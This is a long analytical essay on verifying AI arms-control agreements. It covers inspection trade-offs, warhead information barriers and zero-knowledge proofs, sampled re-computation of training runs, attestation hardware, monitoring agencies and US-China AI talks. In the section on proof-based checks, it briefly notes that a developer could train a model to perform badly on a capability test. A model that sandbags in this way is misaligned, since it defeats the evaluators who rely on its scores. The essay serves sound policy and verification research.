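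Routine inspections can also miss weapons that a state doesn't declare. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared, but it could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and it later concluded that the Assad government had tried to mislead it. Since that government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been looking for the undeclared weapons. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that they may have to pause destroying them for lack of money.

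The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate and provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. In 1995, members began negotiating a verification protocol, and the draft included declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying that the measures would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States thought the proposed access was below the minimum needed to detect cheating and above the maximum it could safely allow.

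Secret biodefence work is particularly awkward because scientists who study how an attack might work do some of the same things as scientists preparing one. For example, American researchers had built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The trade-off made an agreement harder, but he also blames ordinary politics for the protocol's failure, including a dispute over export controls.

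In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects include compliance and verification. Its deadline is the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. When Daley wrote in August 2026, the convention still had no standing verification system.

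### What an inspector could take away

An inspector who has read an exploit can both repair the flaw behind it and use it in an attack. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch that blocked the exploit a month earlier, but in May attackers used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware across computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A foreign inspector's government could likewise patch its own computers and attack unpatched ones elsewhere.

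Cyber tools can also become useless even if no inspector sees them, because someone else may find the flaw they exploit or the manufacturer may rewrite the program. A state would therefore lose little by showing inspectors last year's exploits, but they would learn almost nothing about this year's. AI lets a cyber command replace its exploits quickly and cheaply, so it loses less by revealing an old one, but the inspection also proves less.

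An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, a risk that did not arise when Americans measured neutrons from an SS-25 missile. The inspector's government could also test the copy in private for as long as it liked, looking for inputs that make it fail. The state with the better model has more to lose, so the leader in AI is likely to resist inspection more than its rival. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to give even advance notice of its training runs.

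Daley points out that one cluster of chips in a data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could therefore also learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. Inspectors in Iraq faced the same problem, because they could not investigate how Saddam's security service hid weapons without learning how it guarded him.

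A government could move its secret work into separate buildings and open the others to inspectors. Inspectors would then see fewer secrets by accident, but a violator would put a forbidden training run in one of the closed buildings. The parties could reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by counting the chips that enter each closed building.

The third premise is therefore strongest for exploits and model weights, because inspectors who see the evidence may be able to copy the capability. It is weaker for rules on what chips compute and weakest for counting chips.

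### When governments let inspectors in

Governments sometimes decide that undetected cheating is a greater danger than exposing secrets to inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. After 1985 the two sides worked out narrower inspections, which led to the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their armed forces' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the forces but would not make them more vulnerable.

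Some spying continued under such treaties. Vaynman (2021) writes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that both governments quietly accepted it. The risk was tolerable because inspectors who saw only agreed places could not learn enough to change the military balance. A state's fear of inspection can also change with its politics. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

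Remote sensing can avoid the trade-off. Satellites photograph bases whether or not a treaty exists, so using the images to check compliance reveals nothing new. In the 1920s, spies and newspapers provided the same kind of information about battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards. Vaynman expects cheap commercial satellites to make more agreements possible, partly because a government loses little by showing inspectors a base that anyone can already find in a photograph. The Amorim panel valued overhead imagery highly but did not regard it as a substitute for inspections on the ground.

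Better technology also helps a rival learn more from what the inspected state discloses. Suppose a data centre reports its hourly power use so that inspectors can estimate the size of its training runs. An analyst with AI tools could compare the figures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases, and work out when the laboratory will finish its next model or how often its equipment fails. The rival can also store the figures and analyse them again with better tools in five years. Daley expects the inspected state to assume the worst and release less, and the other side to demand more access in response.

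Some of this risk exists without an agreement, because a rival can already analyse the satellite pictures and job advertisements. The agreement adds only what the hourly figures reveal. But the inspected state cannot easily tell how much that is, because it does not know how good the rival's tools are and the rival will not reveal this. Vaynman judged in 2021 that AI would make agreements less likely overall for this reason. Analysts' tools have improved greatly since then.

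She thinks the inspecting side most needs to be able to prove how little it has collected. A host can control a human inspector's route and confiscate their notes, but it cannot control what they look at or remember. A fixed camera with an agreed view and resolution is easier to trust. An old, well-understood instrument may be better still, because both sides know its limits. A meter that reported only a data centre's total monthly power use would reveal far less than one that reported hourly use, but inspectors could no longer tell one long training run from many short jobs.

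## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Since the 1990s nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on another kind of instrument, which measures in detail but reports only whether an object passed.

Arms-control treaties have mostly counted missiles and launchers rather than warheads. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a warhead, because a state could hand over convincing fakes and keep the real ones. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also indicates how much plutonium it contains and how its parts fit together. An inspector who recorded it could learn design secrets, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries build nuclear weapons.

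### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and reports only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. In a warhead inspection, the host places the closed warhead container next to a shielded case that holds a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the radiation with agreed limits, switches on a green or red light, and erases the measurements.

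Both sides have to trust the same case, but whichever side handles it last could have tampered with it. The host could have rigged it to show green regardless of what the container holds, or the inspectors could have hidden a memory chip or a radio in it. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, note that a version both sides trust has proved difficult to build.

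From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments had plutonium left over from their weapons programmes, some of it still in secret shapes, and the IAEA was to confirm that it never went back into weapons. Prototypes tested whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, and they showed inspectors the results only as lights. The prototypes showed that the method could work, but the two governments never brought the planned agreement into force. The tests also could not confirm that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass.

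Britain and Norway began joint trials in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing hosts from an invented nuclear-armed country and British experts playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock weapon, which used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium, through its dismantling with seals, cameras and an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, tested managed access to a sensitive site.

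Both sides had designed the barrier together, so they knew what it should contain, but they still had to show that the barrier in the room matched the design. One way to do this is for the host to supply several identical barriers. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take others apart.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secrets of either. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure for proving a claim without revealing any other information.

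The host fires neutrons through a warhead at a row of detectors. In the version that Philippe and colleagues built, each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubble counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior, much like an X-ray. But before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detectors so that they already hold the negative of that picture.

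Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles, and at one position the warhead lets through only enough neutrons to produce 500. The host preloads that detector with 700 bubbles. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200 there and at every other position, so the inspectors see a blank image that they could have predicted without any warhead. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to produce 650 bubbles, the total is 1,350. A count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35 by chance, so the inspectors would notice the extra 150.

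A host could try to preload the negative of the fake instead. The inspectors guard against this by randomly choosing which set of detectors to use with each object. One object is a reference warhead that they have reason to think is genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile themselves. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a simple version with two sealed films. If a host has one fake and one film preloaded to match it, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the inspectors pair them, and a 1 in 1,024 chance that the host gets through ten independent rounds.

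For *n* objects, including the reference, Philippe and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that a cheating host escapes:

chance of escape = 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

Here β is the chance that a mismatched object and detector set pass the test because the measurement is noisy. With ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, the host escapes detection at most 19 per cent of the time, and repeating the test lowers that chance.

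The number of bubbles the host preloads must also vary randomly. If the host loaded exactly 700 every time, only the 500 from the warhead would vary by chance, and after enough repetitions the inspectors could work out the 500 from the amount of variation.

The zero-knowledge guarantee also holds only if the host prepares the detectors correctly. A host who presents a fake warhead risks revealing something about it, which helps deter cheating, but an honest host who makes a mistake could reveal some information about a real warhead.

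Philippe and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. They compared the reference pattern with an identical one and with four altered ones, repeating each measurement ten times. The identical pattern passed without revealing its layout, and the method could pick out patterns that differed significantly. The test did not involve plutonium or anything as complicated as a warhead.

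Other researchers have demonstrated a version in which the host puts an "encrypting foil" in the neutron beam, so that inspectors see only the combined effect of the foil and the object. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that such measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove no secret remains in them. The paper's design uses no digital electronics, so neither side has to check a computer for tampering.

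No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge comparison. The INF Treaty's neutron detector, which Fujimoto and Benz present as a model of creative verification, gave its readings directly to the inspectors. Both governments accepted this because counting neutrons outside a missile canister revealed little about the warheads' design.

### Checking a training run

An AI training run has one advantage over a warhead, which is that inspectors can repeat part of it. Lawfare describes the aim as letting one party be certain that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. For a rule on training, the re-running of samples that Scher and Thiergart propose could work like this:

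1. The developer divides the run into segments. At the end of each segment it saves the model's weights, along with the code and data it used.
2. The developer calculates a hash of every record and gives the inspectors one short string that depends on all the hashes. It can't change a record after that without the inspectors being able to tell.
3. Once they have the string, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
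4. The developer loads those records onto a machine that both sides trust. The machine confirms that they match the string, repeats the calculation from the weights at the start of each segment, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
5. The machine applies the agreed rule, reports "within the rule" or "not", and erases everything else.

Cryptographers call the second step a commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree for its commitments. The developer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. With 10,000 records, this takes 14 rounds of pairing. To reveal one record, the developer hands it over along with 14 other hashes, totaling less than 500 bytes, and the other 9,999 records stay secret. The developer should also attach a random number to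 each record before hashing it. Otherwise, inspectors could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

Rival states would also have to agree on a hash function, and each might suspect that the other's national standard has a hidden weakness. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads that combines hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, so that neither side depends on the other's.

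The strength of the procedure depends on how many segments the inspectors check. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and they check *k* at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The run of 10^26 operations that occupied 29,000 chips for 100 days can be divided into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each. A segment is false if the chips were doing something else and the developer invented the record.

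| False segments | Computation hidden | Chance of detection, 100 checked | Chance of detection, 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^25 operations | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^24 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 10^22 | 1% | 3% |

Sampling therefore catches large lies well but often misses small ones. Even a lie about 1 per cent of this run could hide 10^24 operations, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Checking also takes a lot of computation. Repeating 300 segments takes 3 per cent of the original computation, or about 87,000 chip-days, so a trusted data centre with 1,000 chips would need nearly three months.

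Two runs of the same calculation may also differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspectors must either allow a margin of error, which a cheat could exploit, or require the developer to run its chips so that results are exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences. They list as unsolved the harder problem of detecting code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial re-run.

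### Proofs that need no trusted machine

In the procedure above, the trusted machine sees the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would make that machine unnecessary. The developer's own computers would produce a mathematical certificate along with the result, and the inspectors could check the certificate on any computer without seeing the weights or the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of three kinds of claim: that a particular model produced a given output, that every step of training used the data and weights the developer had committed to, and that the training had an agreed property. For example, a developer could prove that its finished model reaches a certain score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for that proof does not depend on how long the training took. Parties to a treaty could use it to confirm that a model meets a minimum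 standard, but a ban on dangerous abilities would be harder to check this way, because a developer might have trained the model to do badly on the test.

The main obstacle to proving every step is the amount of computation required. In 2024 the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes a fraction of a second. If a proof needed a thousand times as much computation as the run it certified, the 29,000 chips in the example would take about 270 years to produce it. Researchers have therefore started with fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model.

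Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" without revealing weights or data. Such proofs are possible for a single answer from a modest model, but not yet for a complete frontier training run.

Proofs that take less computation would not help with every question, because some answers depend on more than calculation. To check whether a targeting model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, for example, people have to judge what is in the pictures. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no single zero-knowledge method can work for all checks that rely on an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment.

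The proof's example is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. A verifier could expose the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which would require knowing its structure. A check good enough to catch the cheat would therefore reveal an honest company's secret.

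Chiesa and colleagues also show a way round this. If the laboratory or the judge signs each answer cryptographically, the company can prove that the signed answers support its claim without showing them to the verifier. Both sides need to trust the signer, because the signer still sees the secret. In a military agreement, the signer could be a panel of experts who examine a state's targeting images and sign their judgements, if two rivals could agree on its members.

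*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives a similar role to an AI model. The model runs inside sealed hardware, examines code, and signs its findings without releasing the code. It could address questions too loosely defined for a mathematical proof, such as whether a drone's software always waits for approval before firing. But the two governments would have to agree on a model, and the code's owner would have a strong incentive to mislead it.

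### How ready the methods are

Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the three approaches as complementary, notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and calls for further research and testing. The methods in other proposals fit these labels roughly as follows.

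| Approach | Methods that fit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Site inspections, interviews, outside testing of models | Inspections could start now; no rival has opened a military model to testing |
| Proof-based | Hash commitments, recomputation of samples, zero-knowledge proofs | Hashing is routine; recomputation lacks a machine both sides trust; proofs of large runs cost too much |
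| Infrastructure-based | Chips that report what they run, network taps, monitored buildings | Some chips have the features, but a state might defeat them; most of the rest is at the design stage |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as deployable today, although they need many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The researchers who devised the scale say its top level is not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice inspections, hardware that certifies what it runs, destructive testing of sample chips, and monitoring for deliberate deception.

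### Hardware that neither side trusts

Hardware attestation is the most developed of the infrastructure methods. A chip contains a secret key, often installed at the factory, and uses it to sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the statement is only as trustworthy as the chip is secure. A government that owns the chip can take it apart in a laboratory, and a government that distrusts the manufacturer may suspect a backdoor.

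The same weakness can affect systems that look purely mathematical. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to prove how a model was trained even if the trainer is dishonest, but the method assumes that the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of the program that records the training. A state with its own chip designers would try to forge that behaviour.

Warhead researchers have dealt with distrust by making their instruments simpler. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II. The chip dates from 1975, when its designers had no reason to hide a backdoor for warhead inspections in it, and its parts are large enough to examine under a microscope. Inspectors of AI systems can't use such simple hardware for recomputation, because repeating even 3 per cent of a large run takes thousands of modern chips or a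 great deal of time.

Making a record that can't be altered later takes much simpler hardware, such as the network devices in the Oxford proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that passes between a data centre's AI clusters and the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. The fingerprints show that certain data went in and out, but someone still has to check whether the declared work explains the data and whether that work was allowed.

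Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes equipment that states could add to existing data centres. The equipment would rely on repeated recomputation and cross-checks until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a related design, the "Glass Perimeter", in which a splitter on the outgoing connection lets both parties see what leaves the building. According to the paper, the remaining work is mostly engineering, but the design is at an early stage and would suit a commercial service better than a command centre, whose messages are secret.

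The sceptics' third premise, that the access needed to settle doubts exposes secrets, is therefore not necessarily true. Inspectors could in principle answer a precise question about a known computation while learning almost nothing else. They can't do so today, at least between hostile states and for large runs, because the machine they would need does not exist.

### What repeated answers reveal

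Even one-word answers reveal some information, and it adds up. If inspectors could ask whether a training run exceeded any figure they chose, they could halve the remaining range with each question and find the run's size to within about a millionth of the original range in 20 questions. The parties could prevent this by fixing one figure in advance and allowing one question per run. But the inspectors would still learn how often the laboratory started a new run, and an answer of "not compliant" would lead to a dispute in which they would ask to see much more.

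Daley argues that negotiators should make "filterability" a design requirement, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent experiments that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He thinks they demonstrate a useful method but do not establish that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state. He wants further tests to repeat questions and combine the answers with information from other sources.

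### True records, missing work

Sampling can test whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. If a developer keeps perfect records of 90 per cent of its computing and leaves out the rest, every segment the inspectors check will match, however many they choose. Compute accounting could reveal the gap, but only for chips that the inspectors know about.

A proof about a computation also does not cover what happens to the model afterwards. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine commercial AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that a provider was serving customers the same model it had evaluated.

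A proof that a model's training stayed below a limit remains valid after an army copies the model, trains the copy for another day on pictures of targets and loads it onto drones. To detect the change, inspectors would need a new hash of the model from every drone, and a drone that regularly transmitted one could reveal its position.

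## Who could do the monitoring

Somebody has to receive the hashes, keep the chip register and guard the machine that repeats part of a training run. Each state could monitor the others on its own, rivals could inspect each other, or states could run a joint secretariat or give the job to a neutral international agency.

### Alone, in pairs or through an agency

A state can monitor others on its own, without anyone's permission, using its satellites, intercepts and spies from the day an agreement takes effect. The agreement can also make this monitoring easier. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. An AI agreement could likewise bar states from putting data centres underground.

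Satellites can't detect what a chip computes, and most countries have few of them. Other governments also have to trust what the monitoring country reports. In early 2003 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of seeking uranium in Africa. The United States had for months held documents describing a purchase from Niger, and in March the IAEA told the Security Council that they were not authentic. Most governments on the Council had no way to find this out without the IAEA.

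Under mutual inspection, which the United States and the Soviet Union chose for the INF Treaty, inspectors have strong reason to be thorough, but they also report everything they notice to the government most likely to exploit it. The engineers best able to inspect a Chinese frontier AI model are probably the Americans who build competing models, and they are the people China would least like to show it to. Mutual inspection also excludes third countries that lack advanced AI, because they have no access to offer in return.

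A joint secretariat, such as the one Daley proposes for the United States and China, puts both sides' experts in one organisation with common procedures. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created one in 1991. Their agency, ABACC, sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and its top post alternates between the two nationalities. The IAEA inspects the same plants, which reassures outsiders that the partners are not covering for each other. The two countries had already settled much of their rivalry by 1991, so ABACC provides little evidence of how a joint secretariat would work between enemies.

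A body with equal numbers from each side can also deadlock. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a commission to check that neither side brought in extra weapons. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members disagreed about inspections in the North, and in 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South.

A neutral agency can report to any number of states, so a country with a tiny intelligence service gets the same findings as a great power. But the agency has only the authority its members grant, and they can be slow to grant it. The IAEA's board took six years after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state could still decline to sign it. AI can change a lot in six years; the best-known large language model six years before the Shenzhen meeting was GPT-3.

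States could choose different monitors for different rules. Counting chips exposes few secrets, so a neutral agency could do it. A machine that checks a training run by repeating part of it needs the model's weights, and two rivals might prefer to guard that machine together rather than let a third party hold the weights. For rules on drones in combat, each side would probably have to rely on what it captured or observed.

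### What makes a monitor neutral

Whoever staffs a monitoring agency, pays for it, stores its data, trains its experts or picks its head can influence what it finds. An agency can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

| Body | Staff | Money | Data custody | Technical competence | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Many on loan from governments | Iraqi funds under UN control, and donations | Leaked to US intelligence | High | UN secretary-general's appointee |
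| IAEA | Its own employees | Members' dues, about a quarter from the United States | In-house | High for nuclear material | Chosen by a 35-state board, with all members' approval |
| OPCW | Its own employees, on limited terms | Members' dues, often late | In-house | High for chemicals | Chosen by the members |
| UK AI Security Institute | British officials | British government | British government, on terms agreed with developers | High for AI | British government's choice |

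Reformers can fix one weakness in a monitoring body without fixing the others. UNMOVIC corrected UNSCOM's problems with staffing and data custody, but Iraq still kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out for almost three years. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but a state can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced experts, which reduced the agency's competence without changing any rule.

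Control over who leads an AI agency is another weak point. In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted to remove their director general, José Bustani, after the United States campaigned against him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

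Competence is the hardest requirement to meet for AI. The British institute has it partly because it is not neutral. American developers give it access to models with the safeguards off because it belongs to an allied government. A neutral agency would have to recruit from a few companies in two countries or train its own people, whose knowledge might be out of date within a year. It would probably also analyse its evidence on chips designed in America or China, perhaps with a model from a country it was inspecting.

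Governments need to trust an agency less if it collects evidence without judging it. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors and offers the same data to every member. Each government decides for itself whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion. This partly answers the sceptics' fifth premise, that no body is both trusted and empowered to judge, because a monitor can be useful without the power to judge. But seismic readings reveal few secrets, and some evidence about AI is more sensitive. An AI agency could share a chip register with all its members in this way, but not a model's weights.

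### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations a far stronger monitor than any that exists today. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to plutonium plants, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) explains that verification looked so difficult at the time that only a body above governments seemed able to catch every cheat.

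International ownership of plutonium plants would have made breaches easy to recognise. Inspectors would have had to work out what each plant was for if countries ran their own, but if only the international authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The equivalent for AI would be an international body that owned all the largest data centres, so that inspectors who found one it did not own would not need to know what it was computing.

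Baruch also demanded that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first, destroying the existing ones within three months and working out the controls later.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Foreign inspectors would have learned the layout of a closed country while the Americans still had the only bombs. Most UN members sided with Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose a vote on punishment. The plan would also have stopped Stalin's own bomb programme while leaving the Americans knowing how to build a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.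 The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Washington ever expected Moscow to accept the plan.

Governments reached agreement when they asked much less of the monitor. The IAEA, founded in 1957, owned no mines or reactors. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists in Geneva concluded that seismic sensors could detect suspicious tremors, so that inspectors would know where to go. The Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted, and some American scientists thought the sensors would miss small explosions. According to The National Interest, the two governments avoided these problems in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere and the sea, which American leaders believed they could detect with radiation sensors, but did not ban underground tests.

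Later agreements added verification measures that the 1963 treaty left out. In 1974 the two governments agreed to exchange geological and testing data, which made it easier to measure underground explosions from a distance. In 1976 the Soviet Union accepted American visits to the sites of peaceful nuclear explosions. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 provides for on-site inspections, but it has never come into force.

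The National Interest argues that this history offers hope for cyber arms control, because better sensors, new organisations and habits of cooperation solved a problem that had looked hopeless in 1946. The comparison is weaker for sensors than for the other two. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away without the tester's cooperation, but nobody has found a comparable signal from a stored exploit. The narrow treaties also did little to stop the arms race. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads between them.

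### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international authority with powers to inspect and audit the most capable AI efforts, and compared it to the IAEA. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was open to a similar agency. Later proposals differ mainly in what the agency would check:

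- Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed in August 2023 that an agency certify countries, as international bodies do for aviation safety. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the agency would check the government. Members would restrict trade in AI with countries that failed.
- Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. Its purpose would be to coordinate rules and spread the technology, not to inspect anyone.
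- Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted an agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips.

The idea of an IAEA for AI came up again at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, recalls someone in the hallway saying that the world needed one. He thinks the idea has "great clarity" and sees why it appeals to poorer countries, which can't do much monitoring themselves and feel that others write the rules for them.

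Edelman thinks international organisations may be even slower than national governments, which already struggle to keep up with AI. He points out that private companies developed AI with help from universities, so no government has a monopoly on it. He worries that an intergovernmental agency could exclude the people who know most about the technology, because in UN language "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. He expects international organisations to find some role, but thinks talks between the United States and China will matter more.

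An international agency could monitor AI laboratories even if they are privately owned. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants because its members passed laws requiring the owners to admit inspectors. The United States could do the same for its AI laboratories, but so far its rules are light. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that the government only encourages companies to submit their models, and that some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. An international inspector would struggle to demand records that the host government could not obtain.

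The dominance of the United States and China is a more serious problem. The five nuclear powers exempt from the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards accept inspections only at places they choose to offer. The United States and the Soviet Union supported this system partly because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China could support an AI agency for the same reason. It could be useful if it kept advanced chips out of undeclared sites in other countries, but it would not check whether the two states were keeping their promises to each other.

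The IAEA also faced a shortage of neutral experts and partly solved it by sending inspectors to train at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Critics could take this as proof that no agency's expertise is neutral. Supporters could answer that inspectors trained there have still contradicted Washington, as the IAEA did over the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. An AI agency that started by monitoring chips would need fewer rare experts than one that had to test models, because counting chips and reading network diagrams require only ordinary engineering skills.

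MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, object to the goal itself. They want any global forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", and they want the US and China to exchange testing methods without negotiating limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, instead wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo takes a middle position, favoring a crisis mechanism and agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous escalation.

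MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons worked because each government already wanted to keep humans in charge, regardless of what the other did. Such promises need little monitoring, since neither side has much reason to break them. But they don't help when a government is tempted to do something its rival fears. A monitoring agency would be most useful in those cases, but governments would also be most reluctant to let it in.

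For now the main obstacle is American policy. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, but that doesn't amount to accepting foreign inspectors either.

### What Washington and Beijing have set up

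The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University scholar calls the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI had developed.

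Before the September summit in Washington, American officials suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-directed cyberattacks. The only evidence for this is one anonymous source quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The idea has some merit because laboratories hold the logs and could warn each other much faster than diplomats could. But they could share only what they noticed and what their governments let them disclose. A company in either country would be unlikely to report that its own country's cyber command was using its model.

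The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a promise to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

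On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and keeps human judgement in command. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences. The Shenzhen pledge followed nine days later, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

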